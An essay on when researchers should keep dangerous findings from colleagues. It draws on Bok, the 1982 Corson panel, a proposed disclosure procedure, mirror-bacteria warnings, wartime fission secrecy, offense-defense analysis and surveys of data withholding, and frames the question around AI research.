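A researcher with a worrying experiment can check for herself whether withholding the result treats her colleagues as equals. If she may keep it from a colleague because she fears harm, he may keep his results from her for the same reason. If she would object to that, she has to explain why her case is different. A director who knows every secret while his staff know only a few must also justify the difference. He may have a good reason, such as the need for someone to notice when two secret projects overlap.

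The presumption about personal matters is less help to a researcher withholding a faster way to train AI systems, because the method isn't a fact about her private life. But Bok also defended some control over secrecy because people need it to protect their plans, actions, identity and property. This suggests that a researcher has a better claim to privacy while she is deciding whether to run an experiment than after she has the result.

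In *To Tell Or Not to Tell*, a review of the book, King complained that the book consisted of examples "informed by a few basic admonitions and precepts". That criticism is fair for a researcher with a decision to make, because she can use the presumptions to work out when she owes her colleagues an argument, but not how strong it has to be.

### How specific the danger has to be

Much more exact conditions came out of the Cold War. In the early 1980s some American officials wanted tighter control over university research because they feared that it was helping the Soviet military. A panel under the physicist Dale Corson, whose members included a former director of the National Security Agency, examined the problem for the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It recommended no restriction of any kind on university research unless the work involved a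 technology that met all four of these criteria:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science in the area soon leads to applications.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques of production.
- Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other possible sources are friendly countries that guard it equally well.

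The criterion about production reflects the panel's view of what an adversary can use. The panel thought published basic science rarely has a direct military application, whereas a practical recipe for making something can be very valuable. It also thought people seldom learn such know-how from papers or short conversations, and usually need to work for months alongside those who have it. If that is right, the researcher would give away little in a ten-minute conversation with the man at the next desk. The exception is Bostrom's idea hazard, where the idea is most of what an adversary lacks.

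The panel also looked for damage that openness had already done. It found that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology on a serious scale, but nobody could show it a documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. The National Academies attributed more of the significant losses to legal equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade than to open communication. They added that the Soviet Union's own compartmentalized secrecy might keep what its scientists learned from reaching its weapons designers. The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a reader who takes an idea from a journal leaves no trace. The panel also warned that Soviet collection was growing and might turn to campuses.

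The panel weighed this uncertain danger against the harm that restrictions would do by deterring the best researchers and students and letting mistakes survive longer. It credited the free spread of information about transistors in the early 1950s with much of the later American lead in electronics, and recommended "security by accomplishment" over security through secrecy.

Even research that met all four criteria would not always become secret. Where classification wasn't warranted, the panel would let the government bar citizens of designated countries from working on a project the government funded, but not from entering the building or taking any course. The government could also require authors to send a manuscript to the funding agency when they submitted it to a publisher. The agency would then have 60 days to ask for changes, and the university would keep the right to publish. The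 panel also wanted the government to count the restrictions it imposed.

MIRI's 2018 policy would have failed these criteria because it covered abstract ideas whose dangers might be years away, while the panel asked for a short path to application and a near-term advantage. The technique for training AI systems faster comes closer to meeting the criteria, because the field moves quickly and the technique is a method of production with civilian and military uses. But the researcher could rarely show that nobody careless already had it.

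The two sides disagree about how to handle slow dangers. A rule that waits for an identifiable, near-term harm will never restrict a basic idea, and by the time the harm is near, the idea will be in textbooks. The panel's reasoning suggests the reply that nobody can pick out the few dangerous basic ideas in advance, so a rule that restricts them would also restrict a great deal of harmless science. The panel also had the advantage of knowing who the adversary was, because its report took American defence policy as given, as one member, Harold Shapiro, remarked. AI researchers lack that advantage, since one member of a safety group may be worried about terrorists and another about a rival company.

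### Who signs, and when the restriction ends

While the panel wrote for governments and universities, Navaie wrote for researchers and reviewers, and he focused more on how they decide than on which results are dangerous. His code for AI safety research makes publication the default and requires somebody to document each restriction as an exception, because people could use undocumented restrictions to hide anything inconvenient. Authors choose a level on his disclosure ladder.

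| Level | What the authors release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, evaluation methods and overall results |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, minus details that could help someone misuse the work, with a logged reason |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who will replicate the work or try to break it |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for withholding it now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen |

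A committee has to approve each restriction. At a minimum it consists of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. They complete and sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
- how plausible the harm is and how large it would be
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access could reduce it
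- which level of the ladder applies
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision

If any part is missing, that alone is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log records the level of restriction, the type of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the restriction and the names of the people who signed. Anyone may challenge a restriction because it is too broad, because the committee is too close to the authors, or because a delay has run past its date. At least half the members of the committee that hears the challenge must be new to the case.

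The date and the log are probably the parts of Navaie's procedure most useful to colleagues. The Corson criteria don't specify when a restriction should end, although industry leaders told the panel that they wanted controls lifted promptly once the United States lost its monopoly on a technology. Under Navaie's procedure, an excluded colleague would know that a restriction existed, who had approved it, when to expect it to change and whom to complain to.

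However, no level of the ladder lets a group hide that a result exists. Conjecture thought the existence of some projects was sensitive, and a rival could learn a good deal from a log entry that names a type of material and two well-known experts in the subject. With a committee, at least two people who otherwise had no need to know must also learn enough to judge the danger. And Navaie designed the procedure for research claims that other people will rely on, and few researchers would convene three people before deciding whether to mention an idea in casual conversation.

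More surprisingly, the form has detailed questions about the harm from release but none about what other researchers lose if they never see the material, or whether somebody else is likely to find it soon. A committee could complete all five parts honestly and still approve a restriction that does more harm than it prevents.

Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works. Navaie describes it as a proposal and has so far tested only whether people can score papers consistently against his wider code. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The field would therefore have to arrange outside scrutiny of its secrets, which it seldom does even for its publications. He also expects a laboratory that adopts the code on its own to fall behind its competitors, so he wants journals, funders and regulators to require it.

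### Weighing harm against cost

A simple test can supply the missing comparison. A restriction is worth its cost if

(*p*<sub>share</sub> − *p*<sub>restrict</sub>) × *H* > *W* + *T*

where *p*<sub>share</sub> is the probability of misuse if the researcher shares the result, *p*<sub>restrict</sub> is the probability if she withholds it, and *H* is the harm that misuse would do. On the other side, *W* is the loss from slower work and *T* is the loss of trust.

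Suppose a researcher has a result whose misuse would do 1,000 units of harm, and that withholding it would do 5 units of harm through slower work and 2 through lost trust (all figures here are invented). If withholding lowers the probability of misuse from 2 percent to 1.2 percent, it prevents 8 units of harm on average. That is more than the 7 it causes, so she should restrict the result. But if other people are likely to rediscover it, withholding might lower the probability only to 1.6 percent. It would then prevent 4 units of harm on average and still cause 7, so she should share the result.

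The harm is equally large in both cases, so she could be right that the result is terrible and still be wrong to withhold it. In the more favourable case, suppose rediscovery has probability *r* and would undo the restriction completely. The benefit is then 8(1 − *r*), which drops below 7 once *r* exceeds 12.5 percent. A restriction that only just passes the test would fail it if there were even a modest chance of rediscovery, so whether it is justified depends heavily on how often and how quickly other people find the same result.

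The test can also mislead a researcher if she considers only secrecy and complete openness. Keeping a result from the public may give most of the protection, and keeping it from her colleagues too may add only a little more.

| Whom she keeps it from | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The public | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| The public and the man at the next desk | 8 | 7 | 1 |

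Complete secrecy passes the test because it prevents 8 units of harm and causes 7. But the last step, excluding him as well, prevents 1 unit and causes 4, because he is best able to help her and will mind most about being left out. She should apply the test separately to each group she might exclude, since a case for secrecy towards strangers doesn't automatically extend to colleagues.

### What the sum leaves out

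The 1,000 units of harm could be an average of very different possibilities, such as a 90 percent chance that misuse would do 100 units of harm and a 10 percent chance that it would do 9,100. The restriction still prevents 8 units on average. Nine times out of ten, though, it prevents less than 1 unit at a loss of 7, so only the 10 percent chance of the worse outcome justifies it. If that chance is really 8 percent, the restriction prevents only about 6.6 units and she should share. Few researchers can tell 8 percent from 10. Someone this unsure would often do better to find out more before deciding, perhaps by asking one well-chosen person.

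The sum also leaves out who bears the losses. The 5 units of slower work could fall entirely on a doctoral student who spends a year on an approach that the researcher already knows is hopeless, while the benefit is spread over millions of strangers. Withholding the information may still be right, but the student has made a sacrifice without agreeing to it or knowing about it, and the researcher has lost nothing. Bok's presumption of equality is useful here because it requires the researcher to consider whether she would accept the rule if she were the student.

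Lost trust is the hardest cost to estimate because trust returns slowly. The 2 units might cover only the first year's loss. If half of each year's loss carries over into the next, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + …, which comes to 4. The full cost is then 9, and a restriction that prevents 8 units of harm is no longer worthwhile. Later secrets may also damage trust more than the first, since colleagues who have already found one will more readily suspect another. A group that judges each restriction separately, counting only one year's cost, could approve every one even though their total cost exceeds the harm they prevent.

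The test is still useful despite these difficulties, but its answer is only as reliable as the guesses that go into it. It works best for showing which guess the decision depends on. If a researcher finds that her decision depends entirely on the chance of rediscovery, she knows to investigate that first.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists chose to warn their field about the danger of mirror bacteria rather than keep it private. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, and life uses nearly all of them in only one. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms. Immune systems and microbial predators recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out lethal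 infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and recommended that nobody create such an organism.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 meeting in Virginia where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and settled on mirror bacteria. John Glass, who attended, recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool. No specialists in immunity or infectious disease were there. Chemists making mirror molecules and biologists trying to build cells from scratch also knew little about each other's progress.

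The biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose research on the subject had funding from the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy, became worried but wasn't an expert in all the fields involved. In February 2022 he raised his concerns privately, over dinner with the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he then consulted. By late 2023 a larger group was asking experts to disprove the danger. Before publishing, its members briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and several other governments and funders, and Glass said they were "trying to not blindside anybody".

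Esvelt was in the same position as the researcher with the worrying experiment, and he did ask. Each new person supplied knowledge that the others lacked, but the process took time. Relman and a colleague visited Glass in early 2024, about two years after the dinner, and Glass realised that much of his work over the previous 20 years might be leading to a catastrophe. The delay doesn't mean that anyone hid the danger from him, since the circle may have grown one expert at a time. But a scientist in his position could reasonably wish he had heard sooner.

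The accompanying *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* explains why the group decided to publish. It concedes that publication would draw attention to a destructive possibility and that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat, but it gives two reasons for publishing anyway. First, mirror bacteria were most likely to come from well-meaning scientists, who would keep developing the necessary methods unless somebody warned them, and who could then cause irreversible harm by accident. Second, the report would for now give very little help to anyone who wanted to do harm, since making such a bacterium within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project. Malicious people would need help from honest scientists and funders, who could refuse it only if they knew the risks. The group wanted discussion of those risks to start while the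 technical barriers were still high.

Every set of conditions weighs against secrecy here. The Corson criteria rule it out because the technology was at least a decade away. The group was also not alone in recognising the danger, since chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed it out in the 1990s. Under Bok's presumption of equality, the scientists working towards mirror life had as much claim to know about the danger as those who had noticed it. The group's private review by outside experts, followed by publication, is close to what Navaie recommends in his later code.

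The cost test needs a small change so that it counts accidents as well as misuse. Suppose, with invented figures again, that silence leaves a 2 percent chance that well-meaning scientists cause the disaster and a 0.1 percent chance that somebody does so deliberately, while a public warning changes these to 0.5 and 0.3 percent. The warning triples the chance of deliberate misuse, but it cuts the total from 2.1 percent to 0.8 percent. Secrecy would then fail the test even if it did no harm to work or trust.

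### Objections to the warning

The main objections to the warning about mirror bacteria were that it came too early and might itself do harm. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubted that the bacteria would compete well in nature. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he compared the proposal to "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime" decades later. He feared that governments would react in unintended ways and stifle useful research. Sarah Carter, a biosafety consultant, agreed that the risks were hard to judge so far ahead, but applauded the group behind the warning for starting the discussion.

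Adamala and colleagues had tried to limit that damage. They recommended no new restrictions on mirror molecules that aren't steps towards a living cell, some of which may make good drugs. They also wanted any work on countermeasures done in an open, international setting "to engender trust". Their proposals restrict what scientists make far more than what they tell each other.

The dispute has since shifted to where the restriction should begin. Ornes reported that UNESCO had recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders had said they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism. Kate Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a cell make mirror proteins, because she thinks the steps from there to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake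 University in China wants to develop them because they might produce medicines more efficiently, and regards a living mirror organism as far beyond present science. If Adamala's limit is adopted, some of the useful research that Ellington wanted to protect will stop.

Because the group published its analysis, people outside it have at least been able to challenge its reasoning. Some have pointed out that certain sugars already occur in both forms, even in disease-causing microbes, and that immune systems recognise both. Esvelt maintains that nobody has yet seriously tried to refute the central claim. The group suggested experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which might narrow the disagreement.

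The warning may also have helped researchers who worry about different hazards. In an online discussion of the technical report, one reader wrote that biosecurity had often seemed "cloaked in secrecy", probably for good reason, so outsiders couldn't tell how serious its dangers were. Mirror bacteria gave them a worst case they could discuss in detail. By October 2025 scientists, ethicists, policy analysts and congressional staff were doing so at a meeting near the US Capitol, described in the Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

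Whether a frightened researcher should publish depends partly on whether the people she tells would be more likely to hold back or to hurry. Mirror bacteria offer few benefits that scientists can't get in other ways, so someone who learns of the danger has a reason to stop and little reason to continue. A faster way to train AI systems, by contrast, would be valuable to almost everyone who heard about it, and a public warning that it works would encourage people to use it.

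## Whether withholding delays those who would misuse a result

Withholding a result has drawbacks but no benefit if the people who would misuse it are about to find it anyway. Those who favour sharing by default tend to think that capable adversaries will get most results regardless, while those who favour withholding think that even a few years' delay can matter a great deal. Nuclear fission is the best test of these views.

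### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

The physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933, having fled Nazi persecution, he realised that if an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, these could strike other atoms and start a chain reaction of enormous power. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. By 1935 Szilard was proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also found secrecy alien, and when he patented his ideas to control them, they suspected he wanted money.

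In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. A chain reaction was possible only if each split released enough new neutrons. Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

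On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group he believed was working on the same question. He said only that a cable might follow if the scientists in New York agreed to restrict publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

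The Columbia physicists had just made the same discovery and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and a fellow refugee, Edward Teller, then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publishing them. When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was likely.

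His friends quickly cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with it.

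The French group refused. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues strongly doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected that manuscripts circulating in four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced their discovery. In early April Joliot-Curie cabled that his opinion was "to publish now".

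Later that month *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. In Britain one of them decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote separately to the War Office. Weart concluded that the publication set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

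According to Weart, only Paris and Columbia were doing the experiment, though both groups had assumed that scientists everywhere were working on it. Columbia had agreed to wait, but the French published, partly because they expected others to. If the French had waited, the silence might not have lasted long, since the basic discovery was public and the question was obvious, but the German letters would probably have come later.

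### American physicists censor themselves

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States mostly kept publishing. The American government left the matter to the physicists. Szilard withheld a paper on how a nuclear reactor could work, and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publications they needed for their careers.

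The kind of reactor they had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep it secret.

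In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner agreed to delay publication, but three weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley scientists who had observed the first step of the process he described. They hadn't seen its connection to fission, which Turner's withheld paper would have shown them.

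Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors, proposing that they send every paper on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee would approve harmless papers, circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers, and eventually publish those with their original dates. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement. Inference (2021) recounts that Berkeley researchers wrote to the *Physical Review* about their discovery of plutonium, but the details were not published until after the war.

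### What the Germans missed

Weart thought that publishing Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, and never got enough of it. On Weart's account, they would have recognized their mistake if they had seen Fermi's result.

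More recent work makes that less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. They found that the graphite the German physicist Walther Bothe tested in January 1941 really was too impure, mainly because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. The table gives their corrected figures, with all impurities expressed as the amount of boron that would have the same effect.

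| Material | Neutron absorption (millibarns) | Impurities (parts per million of boron) |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Least pure American graphite tested | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |

Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. By February 1942 the German army knew that impurities had affected Bothe's result, but it judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, in January 1940, and it was short of coke even for making steel. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, until they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania.

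The secret number, Fermi's 1940 value of 3.0 millibarns, was also inaccurate. Park and colleagues attribute it to errors in the design of his experiment, and his team got 4.9 when they repeated the measurement in 1942. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, had already predicted 3 millibarns in 1939, so the Germans would have learned from publication that an American measurement roughly matched his prediction. That might have led Bothe to look harder for impurities, but it would not have given Germany clean coke. If Park and colleagues are right, hiding the number probably gained the Allies much less than Weart supposed.

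A restriction can delay an adversary only if he is held back by a lack of knowledge. Turner's paper on plutonium may have been more valuable to hide, because it contained an idea that even the Berkeley scientists had missed.

### What the silence told the Soviet Union

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, wanted his country to resume the fission research it had suspended when Germany invaded. According to The New York Review of Books, he became more determined when he found that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that there must be a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one. Linda Hall Library adds that he found nothing on fission from Britain or Germany either.

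By hiding what they knew about fission, the censors revealed that they thought it worth hiding, which was useful information to someone who already understood the physics. Breit's committee did release harmless papers, but evidently too few to make the subject look active. Researchers could avoid giving this clue by continuing to publish dull papers under the same names, but that would mislead every honest reader of the journal as well as the adversary.

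The clue probably wasn't decisive, though. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. In the same museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, said a spy had already sent Moscow a British report showing that a bomb was feasible. The report arrived in October 1941, but nobody acted on it for some time, partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after other intelligence about German work had arrived.

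Holloway also described a case where open publication did help Soviet physicists. Early in the war, the physicist Rudolf Peierls published a method for calculating how much uranium a chain reaction needs, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists built on it and calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms. The Germans could have read the same paper, yet Heisenberg still seemed unsure of the amount in August 1945.

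After the war, many former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept" (*A tale of openness and secrecy*, Physics Today). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Stalin made its bomb project an emergency. Holloway thought that Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without espionage, but more slowly. Better secrecy might therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat, but that would have meant stopping spies, which is much harder than keeping papers out of journals.

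### Attackers, defenders and the chance of a fix

Publication can also help the people trying to prevent harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed a way to compare how publication affects attackers and defenders. They consider whether each group would get the knowledge without publication, and whether each could understand and use it. For defenders, they also consider how many more people would start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to put into use.

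A simple version of this comparison multiplies the chance that attackers have the knowledge, *a*, by the chance that defenders have no protection, 1 − *d*. The figures below are invented.

| | Attackers can use it | Defenders are protected | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, kept secret | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| Software flaw, published | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |
| Pathogen, kept secret | 1% | 5% | about 1% |
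| Pathogen, published | 10% | 15% | 8.5% |

Publishing the software flaw helps attackers, but it helps defenders much more, because programmers can often write a repair in a few weeks and computers can install it automatically. Attackers also had a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Few attackers could make a discovery about a pathogen on their own, and defenders may have no good response to it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine against HIV. If an effective treatment could be developed quickly, publication might help defenders more than attackers.

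Even for the software flaw, first telling only the company that can repair it is better than publishing at once. Defenders might then reach 90 percent protection while attackers stay at 60 percent, which would lower the chance of an attack to 6 percent. This is why security researchers usually warn the company first and publish later.

Some security weaknesses are easy to explain but expensive to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed his own field's custom of publishing weaknesses, but locks can't be fixed with an update the way software can.

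Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the weaknesses exploited by AI misuse are often more like flaws in locks than flaws in software, because they lie in ordinary social habits that are hard to change. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which few would want to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so a result could increase misuse and still be worth publishing.

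In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a restriction most delays attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it themselves. A restriction can therefore be worthwhile even if a hostile state would get round it, provided that many weaker groups would not. German and Soviet physicists were mostly too capable to be in this zone for the basic ideas of fission.

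Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the French argument that somebody else would soon publish anyway, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. If everyone publishes because everyone else will, nobody finds out whether restraint would have worked. But if the others won't hold back, a researcher who follows this advice loses the benefits of publishing and delays no one. The advice makes most sense when, as in 1939, there are few other groups and someone can ask them to hold back.

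In February 2019, the AI company OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It then released them in steps. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. OpenAI released the largest model that November, so the delay lasted nine months at most and mainly affected people who lacked the money or skill to train such a model.

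### How often two people find the same thing

The chance of rediscovery is easier to measure for software flaws than for scientific results, and two teams estimated it in 2017. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had found and kept secret, and estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7 percent of such a collection within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including web browsers and the Android operating system, and found that at least two parties independently discovered 15 to 20 percent of them within a year.

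The two teams used different sets of flaws. The RAND researchers studied flaws held by a private group, which wanted them to stay secret and so had reason to look where others did not. Herr and his colleagues used flaws that people had reported for repair, in popular programs that many others were searching at the same time. Neither team could count a rediscovery that the second finder kept secret.

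The difference is large enough to reverse a decision. The restriction in the earlier example had downsides totaling 7 units. It would prevent about 7.5 units of harm if the chance of rediscovery were 5.7 percent, but only 6.8 if it were 15 percent. These estimates of prevented harm are too low, though, if the second finder also reports the flaw privately.

Both estimates also predate AI systems that search for flaws. These systems probably raise the rate, because many people can now run similar ones on the same code. In 2026, two AI companies separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

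Scientific discoveries are usually harder to make than software flaws are to find, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, so the rate of rediscovery for a typical research result may be lower. But it can be very high when several groups are working on the same question. Weart writes that between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a reactor was possible with a suitable moderator, but did not publish it. In January 1941, Fermi in the United States and Bothe in Germany, working in secret from each other, burned samples of graphite within two weeks of each other to test the ash for impurities. A researcher who wants to estimate the chance of rediscovery should find out how many people are working on the question that led to her result.

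### Whether anyone is paying attention

Some AI alignment researchers doubt that they need to hide their theoretical work, because they think few people would use it. John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, called this the "nobody cares" model. Most papers get almost no citations except from their own authors. Most clever-sounding theoretical ideas fail in practice or need months of further work, so engineers sensibly ignore them until somebody demonstrates them. Wentworth guessed that if he published every idea needed for some advance, but no impressive demonstration, others would achieve it only about 20 percent sooner.

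On this view, a theorist can usually write openly as long as she has no large following and avoids striking demonstrations. Wentworth would still keep to himself any result that would directly and immediately make AI more capable. He also acknowledged that, awkwardly, anyone relying on obscurity has to stay obscure, because people will go back and read her old papers if she becomes famous.

One critic replied that the person to worry about was the rare pioneer, not the average engineer. Suppose an inventor is trying to build the first rocket while everyone else is excited about faster trains. He won't follow the news about trains, but he will search obscure papers for a material that can withstand heat, and will recognise a useful one. The few people capable of a major advance in AI may likewise know what they are looking for. Wentworth found this largely persuasive, and accepted that a pioneer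 could plausibly come across his own work. Flerov was a reader of this kind, and noticed when papers he expected to see had not been published.

Another researcher objected that the model is self-defeating. Alignment research helps only if the people who build advanced AI eventually use it, and the field needs talented newcomers, many of whom want recognition. Work that nobody notices can't reach those builders or attract newcomers. Wentworth answered that people trying to solve alignment would look for his papers, while engineers trying to make AI more powerful would not. That may hold for some topics, but it fails if the same idea is useful for both purposes, which is what MIRI feared.

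Withholding a result may also come too late to delay a rival for long. A researcher might publish many small results because each seems harmless, and recognise the danger only when the last one fits them together. By then, most of what the rival needs is already public. Wentworth thought this objection overstated how much people use unfinished work, and compared such work to a software library that is 95 percent complete, which most programmers would ignore and rewrite from scratch.

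His argument depends on readers having little time. Participants in the same debate pointed out that an AI system trained on published text can take in everything a researcher writes, however obscure. As these systems get better at searching the literature and testing ideas, a rival needs less luck and patience to find a neglected paper and get its idea to work, so obscurity protects a published result less than it used to. The rival can also reach the same idea more easily without the paper, so withholding a result may not protect it for much longer either.

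## What secrecy costs a group that is trying to solve a problem

A restriction that delays a rival also delays the researcher's own colleagues, who might have used the result, found a mistake in it or avoided duplicating the work. Polanyi and Kantrowitz thought this loss was large, but they argued from principle and a few examples. Later studies have quantified parts of the loss. None of them covered colleagues who kept secrets from each other to prevent harm, so their results apply to that case only by analogy.

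### Refusals among geneticists

Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital led the first detailed survey of secrecy in an academic field, published in 2002. According to HealthDay's *Selfish Science*, his team questioned 3,000 scientists at 100 American institutions, and most of the 1,849 who replied were geneticists. Secrecy News' *Secrecy in Genetics* (2002) quotes the main findings. Of the geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind published research, 47 percent had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Refusals had also left 28 percent of geneticists unable to confirm published research.

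Colleagues probably granted most requests, even though 47 percent of the geneticists had at least one refused. HealthDay reports about nine requests per geneticist over the three years. If each request had independently had a 7 percent chance of refusal, 48 percent of geneticists would have had at least one refused. The 28 percent figure is more troubling, because Merton thought that scientists stayed honest largely by checking each other's results.

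Many geneticists believed that withholding did wider damage. MIT Technology Review's *Science Goes Medieval* (2002) reports that 73 percent thought it was slowing progress in their field and 63 percent thought it was harming their relationships with peers. These are opinions, and a scientist who has just had a request refused may misjudge how fast the field is progressing.

The survey does measure secrecy between colleagues, but mostly secrecy for credit or convenience. In a related survey, described in American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002), about 30 percent of geneticists had withheld results from other academics before publication. Most wanted to protect their own or their students' chances of publishing. Distrust was also a reason, with 28 percent saying that others would not share in return. Among geneticists who had shared early, 52 percent said it had led to collaborations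 and new publications, but 35 percent said that someone had beaten them to a discovery. The researchers suspected that the benefits came mainly from sharing within a small group of trusted colleagues. If they were right, a scientist who keeps a result from the public but tells trusted colleagues gives up much less than one who tells nobody.

Junior scientists reported similar harm. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* surveyed 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in 2003. About half said that withholding had slowed their research, 45 percent that it had damaged their relationships with other scientists, and 28.5 percent that it had reduced communication within their own laboratory. Twenty-three percent had been refused access to published research and 21 percent to unpublished research. At most 44 percent had therefore been refused access themselves, so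 some of the trainees whose research was slowed must have been affected by refusals to other people.

### Genes that belonged to a company for two years

The economist Heidi Williams measured lost research directly in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). In 2001 the company Celera released a draft of the human genome while the public Human Genome Project was still working on its own version. Celera restricted the use of the genes that only it had sequenced, which numbered 1,682, or about 6 percent of the total. Each restriction ended when the public project sequenced the same gene, and the project had sequenced them all by 2003.

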